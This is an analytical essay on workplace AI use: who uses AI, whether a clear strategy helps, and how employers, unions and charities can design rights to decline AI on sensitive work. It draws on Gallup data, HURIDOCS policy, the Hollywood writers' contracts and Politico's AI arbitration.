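### Who uses AI, and does a clear strategy help?

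The best evidence on who uses AI at work comes from *The Organizational Transmission of AI* (Makridis, 2026). Makridis analysed surveys from 2023 to early 2026 of more than 30,000 US employees in a panel run by Gallup, the polling company where he works. The share who used AI at least several times a week rose from under 10% to over 27%. Since 2024, most of the growth has come from occasional users becoming frequent ones, and less from people trying AI for the first time.

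Frequent AI use rises with rank and pay. The percentage of frequent users is in the low 40s among senior leaders and the low 20s among staff with no management role. It is nearly 46% among people who earn $180,000 or more and about 19% among those who earn less than $48,000. Some of this reflects the type of work, since about 60% of people in technology and mathematics are frequent users, compared with 15% in hospitality, travel and food.

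The strongest predictor in the study is whether employees think their organisation has a clear AI strategy. Those who do are about 27 percentage points more likely to be frequent users, after adjusting for demographic differences. The study doesn't show that publishing a strategy would raise AI use by that amount.

Strategy is measured by what employees report, and two people in the same office can answer differently. People who use AI every day have more reason to read the guidance, so using AI may make the strategy seem clearer. A company whose staff already use AI heavily also has more reason to write a strategy, or good management may lead to both AI use and a clear strategy. Employees who received more helpful feedback were more likely to see a clear strategy, and Makridis suggests that people infer the strategy from how managers behave. If he is right, a new document from head office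 might have little effect.

Makridis also looked at engagement, meaning how involved and enthusiastic people are at work. Frequent AI use went with higher engagement mainly where employees saw a clear strategy. The extra engagement was 0.213 standard deviations when he compared different people. It was 0.064, less than a third as large, when he followed the same people over time, which removes lasting differences between them. The remaining difference could still have another cause, such as a new manager who explains the AI rules well and is also better to work for.

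The results for burnout are less favourable. Without a clear strategy, frequent users scored 0.115 standard deviations higher on burnout. A clear strategy was associated with a reduction of 0.074, but frequent users were still slightly more burnt out.

A clear strategy may well help somewhat. Several people in the Copilot pilot were unsure of the rules, and one said they had been more hesitant than necessary because they feared information might be sensitive. An employer could measure the effect by explaining its AI rules in some randomly chosen offices first. But a clear strategy can make AI use voluntary or mandatory, so the 27-point difference is not evidence that voluntary use works better than a mandate.

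### What choice protects and what it costs

Staff often have good reasons not to use AI. Munis cites a survey by the software company WalkMe in which more than a third of employees had skipped AI for some tasks because it would interrupt their work or take longer. In the Copilot pilot, people in legal and policy roles found the tool less suitable because their work depends on exact wording and context. A usage target would push a lawyer to run contracts through it anyway, and would give her a reason to accept the result, since rejecting it would make her time look wasted. The freedom not to use a tool limits how many of its errors reach the public, as with the clinicians who ignored most of their AI drafts.

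Letting employees choose whether to use AI can also support trust. If they can decline to use a tool, a manager has more reason to believe them when they say it is useful. The evidence for this is mostly indirect. Duolingo's employees questioned the purpose of its rule, and frequent AI users in the Gallup panel who trusted their leaders reported larger productivity gains, but neither finding comes from a comparison of voluntary and mandatory use.

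The main drawback of voluntary use is slower and less equal learning. People who are already confident tend to start first, and they may improve while their colleagues do not. This could widen the gaps in rank and pay in the Gallup panel. Social pressure can discourage AI use as well as encourage it. Some users in the Copilot pilot said they were less likely to use the tool if their managers or colleagues were hesitant about it.

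Support can reduce these gaps, but a standard training session may not be enough. In the Copilot pilot, people who had spent at least two hours teaching themselves to use the tool were more satisfied with it. The department's own sessions made no clear difference to satisfaction until people had spent at least five hours in them. Interviewees found these sessions too general for their jobs. People who already liked Copilot probably also chose to spend more time learning it, which may explain some of the link between self-teaching and satisfaction.

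An employer could require everyone to learn about AI without requiring anyone to use it. For example, it could give each employee two paid hours to try an approved tool on a harmless task from their job, with an experienced colleague nearby. A press officer might ask for ten headline ideas for an old press release and compare them with the headline she used. Afterwards she would keep her access, and nobody would count her logins. The employer could judge the programme by errors, turnaround times and workloads for all staff, including those who tried the tool and decided against it.

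## The right to decline AI on sensitive work

Trying an AI tool on an old press release carries little risk, but an error or leak involving a torture survivor's statement would hurt someone who never chose the tool. Organisations handle such sensitive work with three rules that are easy to confuse. They can ban AI from a task, let workers refuse to use it, or let the people the work concerns refuse its use.

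Suppose a domestic violence charity has an AI tool that summarises interviews with clients. If the charity bans the tool for interviews, a caseworker can't use it even when her client wouldn't mind. If caseworkers can opt out, one can write her summaries by hand, but a colleague can still put his clients' interviews through the tool. If clients can refuse, he can't use it for those who do. A charity that promises only that nobody has to use AI on sensitive work therefore protects its staff but not its clients.

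### HURIDOCS: task, content and audience

Olgado's *Slowing down without standing still* describes how HURIDOCS, a human rights organisation that builds its own open-source software, wrote its AI rules after surveys and working sessions. These showed that some staff were already testing AI tools and others were uneasy about them. HURIDOCS has staff ask what the task is, what the content is and who will read the result, rather than trying to foresee every situation.

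HURIDOCS's *Internal AI Governance Policy and Framework* (2026) turns these questions into a decision tree. Staff may not use AI on sensitive personal data or material from partner organisations unless an internal AI governance group clears it. They also may not use AI to make final decisions about people, such as hiring, performance evaluations, dismissals and assessments of someone's personal security. For other content, they may use AI to draft, summarise, translate or write code, as long as a person reviews the output. Output that leaves the organisation also needs a note disclosing the use of AI.

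The policy defines sensitive data broadly, as any information related to identifiable people, vulnerable communities, internal operations or partner material. Taken literally, that includes the minutes of a staff meeting. Partners can set limits on their data, which gives the organisations HURIDOCS serves a right of refusal. When a document concerns identifiable people, the policy also requires consent from "everyone involved and implicated", though this presumably isn't meant to include a police officer whom a witness accuses.

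The hiring rule is narrow enough that a manager could have an AI tool rank 80 applicants and then make the final decision herself, despite the risk of automation bias. Olgado describes a broader rule, under which staff don't use AI for decisions that directly affect people. Even under the narrower wording, the manager would need clearance first, because job applications contain information about identifiable people.

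HURIDOCS doesn't give individual employees an opt-out. Olgado writes that the policy "empowers us to say 'no thanks'", but "us" seems to mean the organisation. The policy encourages staff to avoid unnecessary AI use, partly for environmental reasons, so a refusal probably wouldn't surprise anyone. But if the governance group cleared a tool for witness statements, a translator who still thought it unsafe would have no clause to support a refusal.

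### Hollywood writers: a right to refuse, and a price

The Writers Guild of America (WGA), the union for US film and television writers, won an opt-out in the agreement that ended its 2023 strike. *What the 2023 Hollywood Writers’ Agreement Says About the Use of AI* (2023) reproduces the terms. A studio can't require a writer, as a condition of employment, to use a program such as ChatGPT to generate material she would otherwise write herself, but it can require software that doesn't generate material, such as a plagiarism checker. A writer who wants to use generative AI needs the studio's consent.

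The studio can still assign a screenwriter to rewrite an AI-written screenplay. It must tell her where the text came from and pay her at least the minimum for a full screenplay, not just a rewrite fee, plus the extra amount due when a writer starts without assigned material. It can't use the AI text to reduce her credit. Her right to decline AI therefore doesn't keep it out of her work, but the pay rule removes much of the studio's reason for assigning AI text.

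The 2026 agreement (WGA, 2026) keeps all of this until 1 May 2030 and changes only the paragraph on meetings between the studios and the union. A studio must now notify the union in writing if it sells an unaffiliated company the right to train a publicly available commercial AI system on writers' scripts. The union can ask to discuss the deal, including any payment to writers, but the new clause gives it no veto. The clause doesn't require notice when a studio trains its own model.

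Like the charity's clients, writers sometimes face someone else's use of AI. WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a guide to members' rights, tells writers to refuse if a company asks to transcribe their pitch with AI, because the union considers a transcript free written work. A right that covered only a writer's own use of AI would not let her refuse that request.

### Politico: notice and human oversight

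CWA's *It's Your Contract* counts 58 NewsGuild contracts with AI clauses. A few include an opt-out. Inside Higher Ed, for example, can't require its journalists to use AI to complete their work, according to The NewsGuild (2025). Politico's contract instead focuses on what managers must do before they introduce an AI tool.

The NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025) summarises the clauses. Politico must give the union 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before it introduces AI tools that materially affect job duties or could lead to layoffs. Any AI used in newsgathering must meet Politico's ethical standards and have human oversight.

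The dispute concerned two products. Live Summaries posted AI-written coverage of the 2024 Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate on the home page. Report-Builder, made with the company Capitol AI, generated 500-word policy reports for paying subscribers and cited journalists' work in them. According to the NewsGuild's *PEN Guild Heads to Arbitration Today Over POLITICO’s AI Violations* (2025), one summary used the phrase "criminal migrants", which Politico's style guide bars, and reports described Roe v. Wade as still being law and included invented lobbying causes for groups that didn't exist.

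Politico argued that the journalists' contract did not cover tools built by its technology and business staff, according to *AI in Court*, from the advocacy site Boston DSA. The arbitrator ruled for the union on 26 November 2025. He found that Politico had not given the required notice or a chance to bargain over either product, and that both products had published material with errors and without human editing. He wrote that AI "as used in these instances" could not yet match people's accuracy and reliability. Most of what is public about the ruling comes from the union, but Ponsford (2025), in *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’*, reports that Politico's leaders told staff they respected the ruling.

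Negotiating the remedy took several more months. Politico agreed to shut down Report-Builder and not to revive Live Summaries, according to The NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools* (2026). Even this complete victory came well over a year after the union filed its first grievances in August 2024. Report-Builder went live in March 2025, when the dispute over the summaries was already under way.

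An opt-out would have done little for Politico's journalists, because the AI products could publish without them. A reporter can't decline to use a tool that turns her finished articles into something else. She needs to know about it in time to object, and a rule that somebody must check what it publishes.

Some managers don't want to put such rules in a contract. Tyson Evans, an executive at the investigative newsroom ProPublica, told the Columbia Journalism Review in *Fighting the Machine* (2026) that it is too soon to know where the tools will end up, which makes promises in a multiyear contract risky. That objection is fair for a clause about one particular product, but less convincing against a right to notice or to decline, because neither depends on how good the tools become. The studios and the WGA have now kept the same opt-out through a second round of bargaining.

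### How often people refuse

There is hardly any evidence on how often workers use these rights. The best figure comes from the Sacramento Bee, a California newspaper owned by the McClatchy chain. In March 2026, McClatchy introduced a tool there that repackages reporters' stories for particular audiences. TheWrap's *McClatchy Journalists Revolt Against AI* reports that 31 of the 35 members of the paper's union signed a letter withholding their bylines from the tool's output, as their contract allows. The paper complied, and one story ran as "edited by Sacramento Bee staff".

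That is 89%, but it doesn't predict how many people would decline AI on an ordinary task, because the journalists acted together, against one tool, after a week of argument. A byline refusal is also weaker than an opt-out, since the AI version of the story still appears. In October 2026, journalists at two Ohio newspapers began withholding their bylines for 14 days from stories that featured a new AI chatbot. The NewsGuild's *Journalists in Ohio withhold bylines over journalistic integrity concerns* (2026) doesn't give the number who took part.

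No employer appears to have published a count of AI refusals by task, and surveys don't measure this. *Why Are Employees Pushing Back on Workplace AI?* (Rumage, 2025) cites a study in which 31% of employees were actively working against their company's AI plans. That figure might include people who complain about the tool but still use it, and might miss a lawyer who quietly drafts one sensitive letter without it.

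### What refusal does to colleagues

Suppose the charity has six caseworkers, who each spend ten hours a week writing letters to support clients' court and housing cases. A letter takes an hour by hand or 40 minutes with AI, including the writer's own checks. The team would write 90 letters a week if all six used AI, and 80 if two declined.

Either staff or clients must absorb the shortfall of ten letters. If the manager still expects 90 letters, the four AI users must each write two or three more, which takes each of them an extra hour and 40 minutes a week. If she expects the two who declined to match their colleagues, they must each work five more hours. If she accepts 80, ten clients wait longer for a letter that may help them keep a home. An opt-out on sensitive work has drawbacks for clients as well as benefits, and a charity that offers one without planning for the lost time leaves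 its staff to argue over who makes it up.

A caseworker who declines to draft with AI may still have to check AI drafts. If colleagues check one another's letters at random, each of the two who declined will check about 14 letters a week, 12 of them AI drafts. She may feel that she is now responsible for catching the mistakes of a tool she considers unsafe. Hollywood writers face much the same problem when a studio gives them an AI script, though their contract sets their pay for the work.

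The charity could excuse her from checking AI drafts. Each AI user would then check 15 letters a week instead of 13, which seems manageable. The loss in quality may matter more, because the sceptics may be the charity's best checkers. In the annotation experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people who viewed AI favourably corrected fewer of its wrong suggestions. The charity would do better to let her choose separately whether to draft with AI and whether to check AI drafts, and to count any checking she agrees to as part of her workload.

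Refusal can also hurt a career even when no one intends to punish it. According to CJR, reporters at the Idaho Statesman, another McClatchy paper, worry that they will fall behind in page views, which their managers track, if they keep their names off AI-generated stories. At the charity, a caseworker who writes 10 letters a week will look slower than one who writes 15. A written right to decline gives very little protection where an employer also counts AI use in performance reviews.

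### What the organisation learns

The people who check most carefully may be the most likely to decline AI on sensitive work. Their opting out can distort what an organisation knows about a tool more seriously than volunteer bias does in an ordinary pilot, because errors do the most harm in sensitive work.

Suppose a larger charity has ten caseworkers who each produce 100 AI drafts, and one draft in ten has a serious error. Five careful caseworkers catch 60% of the errors in their drafts, and five hurried ones catch 20%. Together they correct 40 drafts and release 60 faulty ones. If the careful five then opt out, the other five produce 500 drafts, correct 10 and release 40 faulty ones.

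| | Everyone uses AI | Careful staff opt out |
|---|---|---|
| AI drafts | 1,000 | 500 |
| Errors corrected | 40 (4%) | 10 (2%) |
| Faulty letters released | 60 (6%) | 40 (8%) |

An AI-drafted letter is now more likely to reach a client with an error in it, but a manager who sees the correction rate fall by half may conclude that the tool has improved. The opt-out still does some good because fewer faulty AI letters go out in total, although the careful five will make some mistakes in the letters they write by hand.

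Forcing the careful five to use the tool would restore the corrections, but managers would no longer learn from their refusals. If four of six caseworkers stop using AI for court letters in the same week, their manager has reason to check the drafts, perhaps months before a client complains. Bob Hutchins, a company founder whom Rumage quotes, calls resistance "a signal" and argues that a worker who thinks a tool makes her work worse may be right. Rumage also reports that many sceptics keep quiet for fear that colleagues will think them obstructive, but declining a tool takes less courage than criticising it in a meeting.

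A ban removes that signal too, because nobody can decline to use a tool that is already forbidden. Under a ban, the charity wouldn't notice if a newer version was good enough to save clients a long wait. HURIDOCS reviews its policy every six months, so it can regularly check whether the tools have improved.

The charity can recover much of the lost knowledge without using clients' cases. It could ask the careful caseworkers to spend two hours a month checking AI drafts based on invented cases, some with planted errors. Caseworkers who object to AI on principle could decline this too, but those who are only worried about their clients might be glad to help.

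### Designing an opt-out that people can use

It helps to agree on a list of tasks before anyone has to refuse one. A caseworker with a court deadline at five o'clock shouldn't have to negotiate her rights at three. The list should keep the organisation's ban, the worker's choice and the client's choice apart. For the charity it might look like this:

| Task | May staff use AI? | May a worker decline? | Does the client have a say? |
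|---|---|---|---|
| Newsletter about opening hours | Yes, with review | Yes | No, since it contains no client data |
| Letter supporting a housing application | Yes, in an approved tool, with review | Yes | Yes, the client can refuse |
| Summary of an interview about abuse | Only with clearance | Yes, even after clearance | Yes, the client must agree first |
| Decision on who gets a refuge place | No | Not needed | Not needed |

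Using AI to summarize the interview should require both clearance for the tool and the client's consent. A governance group can judge whether a tool is secure, but neither the group nor the caseworker can consent on the client's behalf. Ariane Lange, a Sacramento Bee reporter who has covered domestic violence and sexual assault, told TheWrap that she doesn't want to have to tell a trauma victim that she can't guarantee the story won't go into a chatbot. Lange can keep her name off the AI version, but that doesn't keep the victim's story out of the chatbot.

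Workers shouldn't have to give a reason for declining to use AI on sensitive work. A caseworker who once fled a violent partner may not want to explain to her manager why she won't paste a client's similar account into a chatbot. If she had to justify herself, the manager would also have to judge which reasons were good enough. But without reasons, the charity learns where people object and not why, and concerns about privacy, errors and job loss call for different responses. An optional, anonymous question about why people declined would help.

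Deadlines should be the same for everyone and long enough to do the task without AI. At the charity, that means allowing an hour for each letter. A caseworker who uses AI then has 20 more minutes to check the draft, and one who declines isn't late. The charity gives up most of the time AI would save on sensitive letters, but it can still save time on newsletters and routine enquiries. Managers should also leave the volume of work completed on the listed tasks out of performance reviews, or the faster caseworkers will still be rated higher.

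Finally, the organisation should count refusals by task and divide them by the number of times staff could have used the tool. If staff refused it for three of 60 newsletters and 40 of 60 interview summaries, the charity should look at the summaries first. It could compare 20 AI summaries with the original interviews. In a team of six, people can easily work out who refused from a monthly count, so the charity might publish it only twice a year and without names. It should record clients' refusals separately, because a client may distrust a tool that her caseworker likes. It shouldn't set a target for reducing either number, since the easiest way to meet one is to make refusing unpleasant.

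The right also depends on being able to switch the tool off. HURIDOCS requires an audit of AI features built into everyday software such as Google Workspace and Zoom. If a video service summarises every call automatically, a caseworker and her client cannot opt out simply by not using a chatbot.
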